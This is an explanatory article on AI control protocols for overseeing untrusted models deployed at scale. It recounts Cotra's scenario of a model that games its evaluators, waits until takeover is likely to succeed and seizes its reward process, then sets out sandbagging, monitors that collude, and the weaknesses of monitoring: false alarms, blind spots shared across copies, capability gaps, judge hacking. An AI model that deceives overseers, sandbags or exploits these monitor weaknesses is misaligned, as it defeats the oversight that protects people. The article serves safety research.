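# AI control protocols as a response to untrusted models deployed at scale

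## How mass deployment could defeat human oversight

An AI control protocol is a fixed set of checks on a model's actions, meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned. A model is a trained AI system, usually a large neural network that reads and writes text and, increasingly, operates software on someone's behalf. It is misaligned if it works towards ends that its developers and users did not intend. Much safety research tries to prevent misalignment through training or to find it through tests before release. Control researchers plan for the possibility that both have failed without anyone noticing, and look for safeguards around the model that would still prevent serious harm.

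Control protocols matter most when companies run very capable models in very large numbers. One person can supervise one assistant by reading and correcting what it writes, but a company cannot supervise a million copies this way when each works faster than a person. The company may come to depend on work that it cannot check. A detailed account from 2022 describes how this could end in disaster, and its assumptions cover many of the problems a control protocol has to address.

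### A model that passes every test

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagined a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of a research scientist. By transformative AI she means AI that could radically change the world, mainly by speeding up science and technology.

Magma trains its model, Alex, using a method called "human feedback on diverse tasks". Alex first learns to predict what comes next in text, video and other data, and then to imitate what a person would do at a computer. Next, in reinforcement learning, Alex attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts its internal settings to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The tasks include maths puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice. Some rewards come from automatic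 scores, and others from people who judge how good the result seems. These techniques all existed in 2022, but Magma uses them at a larger scale and on harder, more varied tasks.

During this phase Alex stays in the lab, with no connection to the live internet. Magma's staff reward honest and helpful conduct and penalise harmful conduct. When they notice a bad habit, they build situations that give Alex the chance to repeat it, penalise Alex for doing so, and then test Alex on situations they had held back. Cotra expects that after enough rounds, no test Magma can devise will show Alex lying, breaking the law or doing harm.

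When evaluators are wrong, training rewards an answer that matches their mistake more than a true one. Cotra gives the example of a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s. If it worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding this. She also expects Alex to have a high degree of "situational awareness", including knowing that it is a model in training, who scores it and what those people tend to miss. Such a model can exploit every gap in their judgement. Cotra says a model is "playing the training game" when it makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators and disregards their intentions whenever that increases its reward.

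More thoughtful evaluators and more tests shrink the gaps, but they do not make honesty score higher than playing the training game. Even if Magma closed every gap, the two would only tie. An honest model and a model playing the training game can therefore produce the same clean record in the lab, and Magma cannot tell from that record which one it has.

Then Magma releases Alex. Training a large model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that can train one already has the chips to run a great many copies. Cotra suggests hundreds of thousands or millions. The copies get whatever their work requires, which may include money or remotely operated machinery. They design chips, write software and do AI research, and the proceeds pay for more and better copies. Before long, Magma's researchers are like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of history up to 2022. They cannot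 tell how many parts a given factory should make this quarter, but they can still see whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off, so they come to base Alex's rewards on these coarse results.

A model that games its evaluators in the lab does limited damage. After release, the same strategy has a new and better option, which is to seize the process that hands out the rewards. Cotra argues that it makes little difference whether Alex really aims at reward. Most other aims it might have picked up in training would also go better if people could no longer retrain it or switch it off. She concludes that AI systems are more likely than not to take over, provided that three simplifying assumptions hold:

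- Under "racing forward", companies train the most powerful models they can and do not stop short of models that could defeat humanity.
- Under "HFDT scales far" (the letters stand for her name for the training method), larger models and harder tasks are enough to produce systems that advance science by themselves, with no change of strategy.
- Under "naive safety effort", companies work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

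Cotra finds the second assumption plausible, but she adopted the other two as a starting point for discussion, not as forecasts. The sharp line between lab and release is also a simplification. She expected slower progress, more division of labour between models, and training that continues through years of use.

Control protocols reject the third assumption, the naive safety effort, but keep the other two. A company can keep racing and training as before, and the protocol takes the resulting model as given. The company adds precautions in case the model works against it. Cotra saw a problem with dropping only one assumption. If companies race, the least cautious may pull ahead, and the leading models would then be built with only a naive safety effort after all. A protocol protects people only from the models of companies that pay for it and keep it running.

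### Three ways oversight can fail

To oversee a model, people have to see what it does, understand its actions well enough to judge them, and be able to stop the model. Mass deployment makes each of these harder, and a check that helps with one may not help with another.

The simplest problem is that there are too many actions for people to read. Suppose, for illustration, that a million copies each take a thousand actions a day. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action gets through 480 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need about two million reviewers, or two for every copy. Speed makes this worse. Cotra expects a single copy to write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages in a few minutes. Still, as long as people can judge any action they open, they can respond by reading a sample or having a machine select which actions to review.

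Reading more logs does not help once people no longer understand the actions in them. A reviewer opens a log, finds a design for a chip or a change to a training program, and sees nothing wrong because they cannot follow it. The viewer from 1700 has the same problem, and it is why Magma has to fall back on coarse results. It also makes the remedies for volume less effective, because even a perfectly chosen sample is of little use to a reviewer who cannot interpret it.

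The remaining failure comes after detection, when people may understand the harmful action but still leave the model running because they would lose too much by withdrawing it. The underlying cause is dependence, meaning reliance on models, for work and for judging the work, that makes them hard to oversee or withdraw. Cotra addresses this in one footnote, where she writes that Magma, the company in her scenario, could respond to a warning sign by shutting down its model, Alex, altogether. Under competition, however, this could be "extremely costly", and another company would probably deploy a similar system anyway, perhaps a more dangerous one.

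*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how growing dependence on AI could cost people their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coup. It predicts that AI labour will be too fast, too large in volume and too complex for people to supervise closely. It also predicts financial markets that move too quickly for human participants, laws that citizens cannot follow without AI assistance, and official decisions whose review, if it happens at all, may rely on more AI. The paper attributes this loss of influence mainly to competition, because firms that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to firms that hand over control. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines more necessary. Once much of social and cultural life runs through AI systems, people who stay out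 are at a disadvantage. Some of this reliance is already visible among AI developers, who now use models internally to automate safety testing and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026).

The two accounts also differ over what has to go wrong. Cotra's requires a model that turns against its developers, while Kulveit and colleagues' does not require a coordinated bid for power. On their view, economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and can become less responsive to them. If AI does most of the work, institutions more generally could come to depend less on people and drift away from what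 they want, even while every model carries out its instructions correctly. Kulveit and colleagues therefore claim that methods for aligning individual AI systems are not sufficient.

Control protocols check for harmful actions, so even a perfect monitor would miss a gradual loss of human influence if each hiring decision and drafted regulation looked acceptable on its own. The case that this loss will happen rests on economic reasoning and historical comparison. The paper suggests measuring it in future work, for example by tracking AI's share of national output or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The argument also depends on incentives, some of which governments or firms could change.

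### Why punishment may select for patience

Cotra finds little comfort in the possibility that a misaligned model would try something early, fail, and give Magma's staff a clear warning and a chance to correct it, because of how Magma is likely to respond. The staff would attach a large negative reward to the offence, search past records for similar conduct to penalise, and build artificial situations in which to train the behaviour out. She expects the misconduct they can detect to fall dramatically.

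However, staff can penalise only the acts they find. A model can avoid the penalties equally well by never committing such acts or by refraining only when people could still punish it afterwards, so the penalties don't favour the first disposition over the second. A successful takeover would also remove the people who impose the penalties, so it would never be punished.

Cotra makes the argument in words, but a little algebra shows how it works. Let C be the total reward that a model can expect if it goes on cooperating, M the reward after a successful takeover, F the reward after a failed one, and p the probability of success. An attempt has the higher expected reward when

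pM + (1 − p)F > C, that is, when p > (C − F) / (M − F).

Harsher punishment lowers F, which raises the threshold on the right. If M = 100 and C = 60, again as invented figures, an attempt is worthwhile with F = 0 once its chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. With F = −300, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. This deters attempts with odds between 60 and 90 per cent, but those are also the attempts that would have failed fairly often and alerted people. The ones that remain succeed at least nine times in ten. As long as M is larger than C, no finite penalty raises the threshold to 100 per cent, and in Cotra's story p keeps growing as the copies multiply and their overseers understand less.

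Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. If acting too soon reduces the model's reward and waiting does not, training favours waiting, even if the model never makes this calculation or represents anything like a plan. Cotra does expect the model to plan, because Magma deliberately trains it to be able to.

Some researchers have suggested to Cotra that honesty or obedience may be an especially simple strategy for a neural network to learn, so training might settle on it even if a less honest strategy would receive slightly more reward. Cotra thinks it is risky to bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a model that can do a scientist's work, yet fail to find the strategy with the higher reward. This is a judgement about how networks learn, which she does not claim to have proved. Observation will not easily settle the question, because detected misconduct would decline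 steadily whether training had worked or had only made the model more cautious. The decisive experiment would give a model a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely do, and a capable model might recognise a staged one.

Evidence since 2022 supports Cotra's premise that models will come to recognise their situation. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less trustworthy. This does not show that penalties have made any model patient.

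If she is right about the danger, what a company does after detecting an offence matters as much as detecting it. The company can block the action, investigate, restrict the model's permissions or withdraw the model, all without using the offence as a training signal. Casper and Mindermann also warn that developers who train a model against the output of a monitor, a system that watches the model's behaviour, risk making the monitor less reliable.

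### Limiting what a misaligned model can do

Control protocols are meant to work despite this uncertainty. A developer assumes the model is misaligned and limits the harm it can do. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey of the field, frames the aim as a question of whether people can still get useful work from early transformative systems while preventing sabotage, if those systems are misaligned and actively trying to get round safety measures.

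Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), gives a similar rationale. Good training and supervision might be enough in principle, but in practice some gaps will remain, so further defences should work even when the model is misaligned. The plan compares the model to an untrusted insider, someone with legitimate access who may be working against the organisation. The standard precautions against such a person are to restrict access, keep logs, look for unusual activity and audit. A model's permissions can be narrower than a human employee's, because its tasks are likely to be more specialised.

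*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes handling this volume with layers of monitoring. A system that is cheap to run checks the model's outputs first and passes the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable, more expensive monitors. In the earlier example of a billion actions a day, a first layer that passed on one action in 100,000 would leave 10,000 cases, which 21 people could read. However, safety would then depend on whether the first layer missed any harmful actions.

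The protocols class a model as untrusted if it is capable enough that its developer cannot rule out deliberate, hidden misbehaviour, and as trusted if its developer judges it too weak to deceive its overseers deliberately. A trusted model does not necessarily have good intentions. Four checks use this distinction or work around it.

In trusted monitoring, a trusted model scores an untrusted model's actions and passes on suspicious ones for review. The trusted model uses little enough compute to check every action, but it is weaker than the model it checks.

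In untrusted monitoring, an untrusted model, often a copy of the one doing the work, checks the output. It can assess more difficult work than a weaker, trusted model could, but it may have the same flaw it is meant to detect.

The audit budget is the limited number of actions that people can examine closely. An audit's value depends on how they choose those actions and on how rare harmful actions are.

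Resampling draws a second answer from the model for the same situation, either to compare with the first or to replace it. If the model produces harmful answers only occasionally, the second will usually be harmless.

The approach took shape in late 2023. Casper and Mindermann cite a paper that Greenblatt and colleagues released that December for the idea of monitoring smarter, untrusted systems with a combination of people and weaker, relatively trusted systems. Cotra had hinted at the approach in the footnotes to the 2022 scenario, where she mentions that models almost as intelligent as Alex might help to supervise it, possibly better than people could, and that a developer might reward copies of Alex for pointing out one another's lies. She thought the first idea was far from straightforward, partly because developers might have little time to use it before models became too capable to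 control easily. She thought the second would require significant caution.

A few measures make it possible to compare the checks. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that a check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Both are needed, because a check that flagged every action would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the model being checked and the person or model checking it. Two checks have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than they would by chance. The more correlated their failures are, the less safety the second check adds.

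The following explanations of the four checks draw on the general theory of detection, sampling and redundancy, which is older than AI control and also applies to smoke alarms and tax inspections. They do not cover experiments on particular protocols.

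## A weaker, trusted model checks a stronger one (trusted monitoring)

In trusted monitoring, a weaker, trusted model checks an untrusted model's proposed actions before they take effect. An action might be a change to a program or a command to run on a server. Software sends the trusted model the proposed action, the task and a record of recent steps, and the model scores how likely the action is to be harmful, say from 0 to 100. If the score is below a threshold the developer chose in advance, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the software blocks it or passes it on for a closer check.

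Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, lists several ways to respond when a monitor flags an action. The developer can shut the model down, but the drawbacks are so large that the plan usually favors an audit, even when the monitor is extremely confident. The developer can also replace the action with a safer one. Often the safest replacement is to do nothing, but a self-driving car heading towards a wall needs a new instruction as well as a block on the old one. Handing over to a weaker, more trusted model may also fail if that model cannot manage or safely wind down what the stronger model began. The plan suggests regular drills in which the fallback takes over.

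### Where to set the threshold

No threshold perfectly separates harmful actions from harmless ones, because some look alike. A routine clean-up script deletes old log files, and so would a model hiding evidence. If the threshold is low enough to flag the model, the monitor also flags the script, and raising the threshold to avoid that false alarm lets the model through. Raising the threshold therefore lowers both the false alarm rate and the detection rate.

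Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from zero on both rates, when the monitor flags nothing, to 100 per cent on both, when it flags everything. A monitor that flagged actions at random would trace the straight line between these points, so a useful monitor's curve must lie above that line. Changing the threshold only moves a monitor along its own curve. To raise the curve, the developer must use a better monitor or give the existing one better information.

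Suppose a company's models take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. It catches nine of the ten harmful actions, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. The company therefore receives about 10,009 alarms a day, of which fewer than one in a thousand are genuine.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for working backwards from evidence to its cause. Let r be the share of all actions that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Then

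share of alarms that are genuine = rD / (rD + (1 − r)F).

In the example, r is 0.00001, D is 0.9 and F is 0.01, so about 0.09 per cent of alarms are genuine. Perfect detection would raise this share only to 0.1 per cent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.001, with detection unchanged, would raise it to about 0.9 per cent. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag no more than about one in 111,000 harmless actions.

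A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful actions. The table below shows how the same monitor would perform at different thresholds. It uses the textbook assumption that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, spaced here so that one threshold gives the rates in the example.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | False alarms a day | Genuine share of alarms |
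|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.5% | 9.8 | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 90% | 9.0 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7.0 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 100 | 4% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 2.6 | 10 | 20% |

When the list of alarms is short enough for one person to read, the monitor misses more than half of the harmful actions. Real scores may not follow bell curves, which would change the exact figures, but there is some tradeoff between false alarms and missed harmful actions for any monitor whose scores for harmful and harmless actions overlap.

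### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of cases that are really harmful, and overlooking it is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) applied the idea to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site whose machines write a million log records a day, with two break-ins a day that each leave traces in about ten records. Even if the software caught every trace, only about two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine if it flagged one harmless record in 100,000, and about 2 per cent if it flagged one in 1,000.

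The detection rate mattered much less. When Axelsson lowered it from 100 to 70 per cent at the stricter false alarm rate, the share of alarms that were genuine fell only from about 66 to 58 per cent. He concluded that the main limit on such software is how well it avoids false alarms. In the published results he reviewed, several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times his target, though a few came close to it. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption. A developer that monitors its own models has even more trouble estimating a base rate, because it may never have confirmed a deliberate harmful act.

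False alarms take up human hours and change how people respond to alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this with security staff, so he turned to research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills, large ships and similar settings. It suggested that most operators would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. On this evidence, a reviewer who sees a thousand harmless cases for each harmful one may approve the harmful one. The whole system would then catch fewer harmful cases than the monitor flags.

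Axelsson was less worried about cases that raise no alarm, since almost all of them are harmless. In the million-action example, only about one in 990,000 unflagged actions is harmful. But one missed harmful action a day adds up to 365 a year. The low average rate is less reassuring for a control protocol, which exists because a single action, such as copying a model to an outside computer, might do irreversible damage.

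The result also depends on how much the monitor examines at once. If an attack takes three recognisably harmful steps, a monitor that detects each with 90 per cent probability has one chance in a thousand of missing all three, provided its misses are independent. If each step looks innocent by itself, a monitor that scores them separately may catch none. Axelsson left open the related question of how much data a detector needs to see before one can fairly say that it has missed an intrusion. A developer can give the monitor a longer record, but longer records take more computing time and may be harder for a weak model to follow.

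*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on break-ins, addresses the same dilemma with unreliable alarms, in which acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which optimise the timing of the response. A developer could likewise let a mildly suspicious model continue for a while and act if more flags follow. This is reasonable for a badly written report, which someone can correct the next day, but the software has to hold any action with irreversible effects until the check is complete.

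### Cheap monitors before expensive ones

The company can add a second monitor that checks only the cases the first one flags, instead of raising the threshold. Suppose the second monitor also detects 90 per cent of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, and that its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. On average, it flags 8.1 of the nine harmful actions that reach it and 500 of the 10,000 false alarms. The company now has about 508 alarms a day, about eight of them genuine.

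With the second monitor, about one alarm in 63 is genuine, compared with one in 1,100 before, but the system misses nearly one more harmful action a day. A single monitor from the table, with its threshold raised until it produced the same 500 false alarms, would catch only about six harmful actions. The second monitor does better because it adds new information about each case, which raising the threshold does not.

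The gain depends on how independent the two monitors' false alarms are. If the clean-up script looks suspicious to both monitors for the same reason, the second will not dismiss it. In the worst case, the second monitor also flags every false alarm from the first, and the company still has 10,000 to read.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* proposes layered monitoring, in which the first layer might be simple filter rules or a program that looks for unusual behaviour. This layer should have a high detection rate, even if that means many false alarms, because later layers check only what it flags. The system would let actions with minor consequences through with little checking, settle obvious cases quickly, and reserve effort for actions that are both consequential and hard to interpret.

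Checking in two stages saves a lot of money. Suppose a check by the first monitor costs one unit and a check by the second costs a hundred. Running the second monitor on all million actions would cost a hundred million units. Running the first on every action and the second on only the 10,009 flagged ones would cost about two million.

A monitor that is cheap to run must also escalate cases it does not understand. A score of 50 may mean that an action looks somewhat suspicious, or that the monitor could not follow it. In its plan, Google DeepMind therefore calls for monitors whose stated confidence matches how often they are right, but notes that language models report uncertainty unreliably. Unfamiliar situations are the hardest for monitors to judge, and they are also where the untrusted model's training is least likely to have prepared it to behave well.

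The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes "defence-in-depth", in which several imperfect safeguards each have a chance to stop a harmful event, so one can succeed where another fails. In a chain of monitors, by contrast, an action becomes a final alarm only if every layer flags it. The company could apply defence-in-depth by running both its monitors on every action and responding if either flags it. With independent errors, they would catch 9.9 of the ten harmful actions but produce about 59,500 alarms a day. A shared blind spot would reduce the gain, because the second monitor would miss the same actions as the first.

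A developer might combine the two designs, using a wide net for actions that could do irreversible harm and a chain of filters for everything else. However, the same report warns that attacks designed to defeat each layer in turn can still get past several safeguards. It is therefore harder to assume that the safeguards are independent when the harmful actions come from a capable model that may know about the checks.

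### Too weak to scheme but able to recognise harm

The detection and false alarm rates in these examples are invented. Casper and Mindermann judge that monitoring is highly useful in practice for building safer systems, but that monitors are imperfect and vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Trusted monitoring also requires a monitor that is too weak to plan a deception but can still recognise harm in the work of a much stronger model.

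A model might be able to recognise harmful actions without being able to deceive its overseers deliberately. To deceive them, a monitor would need some understanding of its own situation, an aim that conflicts with theirs and a plan for hiding it. To help the untrusted model, it would also have to tell which harmful actions to let through. A monitor can recognise an attempt to switch off a security log without being able to carry it out, as long as it can identify what the log is for and that the task gave no reason to touch it.

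Some harmful actions are much less obvious. A flaw hidden in a new encryption method may be visible only to an expert, and a model with that expertise may also be able to scheme. As the untrusted model's work becomes more specialised, the level of ability a monitor needs may get closer to the level that would make the monitor itself untrusted. Developers do not know what either level is.

Google DeepMind's plan would test candidate monitors for situational awareness and strategic reasoning, and use a model that does badly on both. Size alone is a poor substitute for these tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared how well openly available models can tell a test from real use, which is one part of situational awareness. It used AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen test above a randomly chosen real case, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.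 Models with up to two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, scored close to 0.5. The best model, with 14 billion, scored 0.714, below an earlier human result of 0.819.

A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07. Training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17, so it could have a larger effect than making the model ten times bigger. The slow growth leaves some hope for a monitor that is knowledgeable but not very aware of its situation. However, a developer would probably want a monitor that follows instructions, and training it to do so may also make it more aware. A model's failure to recognise tests is also weak evidence that it could not deceive people in some other way.

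A model may also do badly on tests of weakness on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer should not class a model as trusted if it can do this convincingly. A model's size, age and the amount of computing power used to train it offer some independent evidence of weakness, because the model cannot fake them. This evidence is stronger for an old, small model than for a recent one.

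Reusing last year's model as the monitor, which the plan calls bootstrapping, does not avoid the problem. It makes sense if the earlier model is known to be aligned, but a control protocol cannot assume that. Casper and Mindermann describe the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap. Trusted monitoring tries to avoid the need for that verification by using a weak monitor, but this limits how far the developer can upgrade it. The untrusted models have no such limit, and if they keep improving while the strongest usable monitor does not, the capability gap between them will widen.

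### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the effect of such a gap with four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers discuss who among them is the hidden enemy and vote on whom to remove.
- In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is correct.
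- In Backdoor Code, one model adds a hidden fault to a program and another inspects the program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to keep a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates events and decides the outcome.

They let models of different ability play both roles and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Each model has one score as a Guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Guard's chance of winning is

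p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Players with equal scores are equally likely to win, and a Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers and vote for the better one. A gap in general ability can differ from the gap in skill at a game. For example, suppose players with the same general ability are evenly matched at the game, and each extra point of general ability adds half a point of skill at it. A Houdini with a 400-point lead in general ability is then only 200 points ahead in the game, and the Guard wins about 24 per cent of the time.

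The researchers modelled this relation in three stretches. Below some minimum of general ability, a model cannot play, and small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, skill rises linearly with general ability. Eventually it may level off, as it does in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The slope of the middle stretch measures how much skill a model gains as its general ability increases, and it can differ between the two roles.

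The effect of general ability differed between games and did not always favour the Houdini. In Mafia, extra ability helped the villagers more than the enemy. In Debate and Wargames, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis stayed roughly level. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the models that hid the faults more than the models that looked for them. The reason was partly reassuring, because more capable models succeeded more often only in that more of their altered programs worked as intended. Their working faults were no harder to spot.

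Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model had a general lead of 400 points. The estimates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for Wargames, and they fell further for larger gaps. The Debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

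These estimates already allow for "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and checks one stronger still. The researchers used whichever number of steps gave the best chance of success, including a single step. In their model, a single weak monitor checking the strongest model directly could therefore do no better than these figures, and would often do worse.

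The numbers should not be used directly in the million-action example, because winning a game of Mafia is different from flagging a harmful action at a known false alarm rate. The models were also following instructions to play a villain, the hidden faults were often obvious to people, and the escape happened only in a story. Engels and colleagues acknowledge these limits. The variation between the games is more informative than any one percentage, because a developer has some choice over the game. They recommend arrangements that favour the overseer from the start and in which the overseer gains more from extra ability. Narrow permissions are one way to do this. If a model has no legitimate reason to use the network, even a weak monitor can recognise an attempt to use it.

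More recent experiments suggest that tools can make up for some of a monitor's weakness. *FormalJudge* (2026) took four sizes of model from one family, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and tested all 16 pairings of judge and agent. The agents carried out tasks, and the judges had to detect deception by them. Ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Asking the judges to reason at length did not reliably help. In the alternative method, the judge only extracted simple facts from the agent's output, and conventional logic software checked whether those facts broke a rule. Accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for every size of agent, even with the smallest judge. The method needs rules precise enough for logic software, so it suits a ban on spending more than a set amount better than a ban on misleading advice.

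A stronger monitor does not always improve detection enough to justify its higher cost. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that models checking other models' answers rejected a smaller share of the wrong ones as the answering model became more capable. The advantage of a strong checker, GPT-4o, over one with 7 billion parameters also shrank, since both missed more. On very hard problems, a better checker brought little improvement. If monitoring follows this pattern, a developer that introduces a more capable model cannot count on a moderate monitor upgrade to restore the detection rate.

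The kind of mistake also matters. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found no relation between the capability gap and error detection on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where pairs of models of the same size but from different families did best. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering answer choices, stronger checkers did better, with a correlation of 0.63. A checker may need more knowledge when the other model's mistake comes from a missing fact, while on other tasks coming from a different family is enough. For trusted monitoring, this favours choosing a weak model from another family over an older version of the monitored model.

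Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, questions whether the gap is the right thing to measure. He trained two very small models on school maths problems and rewarded them when a judge model, which did not see the correct answer, accepted their solutions. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the model it judged. The judges came to accept more answers, but the answers did not clearly improve. In one pairing, acceptance on fresh problems rose from 57 to 91 per cent while accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent. The strongest of the main judges accepted a solution that was correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

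The judges that were best at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. In one comparison, a judge with a larger lead over its model failed sooner than a better judge with a smaller lead, the opposite of what a theory based on the gap would predict. Wang's twelve pairings were too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's initial accuracy from that of the gap, and the models were far smaller than those companies now deploy. A careful developer would also avoid rewarding a model for satisfying its monitor. Still, the result is a reason to measure a monitor's accuracy on the actual task instead of inferring it from a general ranking.

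Most of this evidence concerns honest mistakes or models that were instructed to deceive, whereas a control protocol has to deal with deception that comes from training. *Did you lie?* (2026) found that lie detectors worked better on more capable models, an encouraging exception to the usual effect of a capability gap. But on models specially trained to conceal something, the median accuracy of three methods fell from 81–85 per cent to 50–65 per cent, where 50 per cent is no better than chance. A developer that tested its monitor only on models without this training would greatly overestimate the detection rate on models with it.

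## A model checked by copies of itself (untrusted monitoring)

When no trusted model is capable enough to judge the work, the only models that can check it are about as capable as the one that did it, so the developer cannot trust them either. The easiest to obtain is a second copy of the model that did the work.

The copy has the same weights as the worker, which are the numbers set in training that determine a model's responses. It has no memory of doing the work, and it scores the proposed action as a trusted monitor would. Because a copy costs as much to run as the worker, a developer might use it only for cases that a cheaper monitor flags or cannot evaluate.

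An untrusted checker can fail in two ways. It may share a blind spot with the worker, so both make an honest mistake about the same case. It may also recognise the harm and deliberately let it through, which is collusion. Blind spots should show up when the developer tests the checker on harmful actions, but a colluding checker could behave well whenever it recognises that it is being tested.

### How shared blind spots weaken a second check

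Suppose the worker and the checker each fail on a share p of cases. The worker fails by producing something harmful, and the checker fails when it would not recognise harm in that case. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability p × p. Their correlation, ρ, is 0 in that situation and 1 if they always fail together. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, statisticians define it as

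ρ = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where P is the chance that both fail. Rearranging gives

P = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If the worker and the checker each fail on 10 per cent of cases, both fail on 1 per cent when the correlation ρ between their failures is 0, and on 6.4 per cent when ρ is 0.6. The checker misses a fraction P/p of the worker's failures, where P is the chance that both fail and p is the chance that either one does individually, so it detects a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.6, a checker that judges 90 per cent of all cases correctly catches only 36 per cent of the worker's failures.

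| Correlation ρ | Both fail, if p = 10% | Detection rate on the worker's failures, if p = 10% | Joint failures per million cases, if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 301 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% | 600 |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 1,000 |

Correlation between the models' failures does the most damage when failures are rare. If each model fails on one case in a thousand, even a correlation of 0.01 makes joint failures about eleven times as common as they would be if the models failed independently. A correlation that small is also very hard to rule out. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, argues that when software must be extremely reliable, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

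### Separately written programs that failed together

By the 1980s, engineers were using redundant programs in safety-critical systems. In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority's output. With only two programs, a disagreement can trigger a safe response. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 disconnected if their two programs differed by more than a set amount, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. Neither system could detect an error if both programs made the same one.

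*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested how often that happens. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked separately, using a specification from which an earlier experiment had helped remove ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a well-tested reference program.

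Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases. However, two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed. Every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared classroom does not explain them. For example, more than one student remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that the same is true at 180 degrees. This fault made one program fail on 37 cases, and another program with the same fault failed on all 37.

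Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Testing might also remove unusual mistakes and leave the common ones, which would be a problem for AI developers, who test their models heavily and correct the faults they find. The researchers cautioned that they had studied small programs for a single application, and that their result did not make multiple versions useless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

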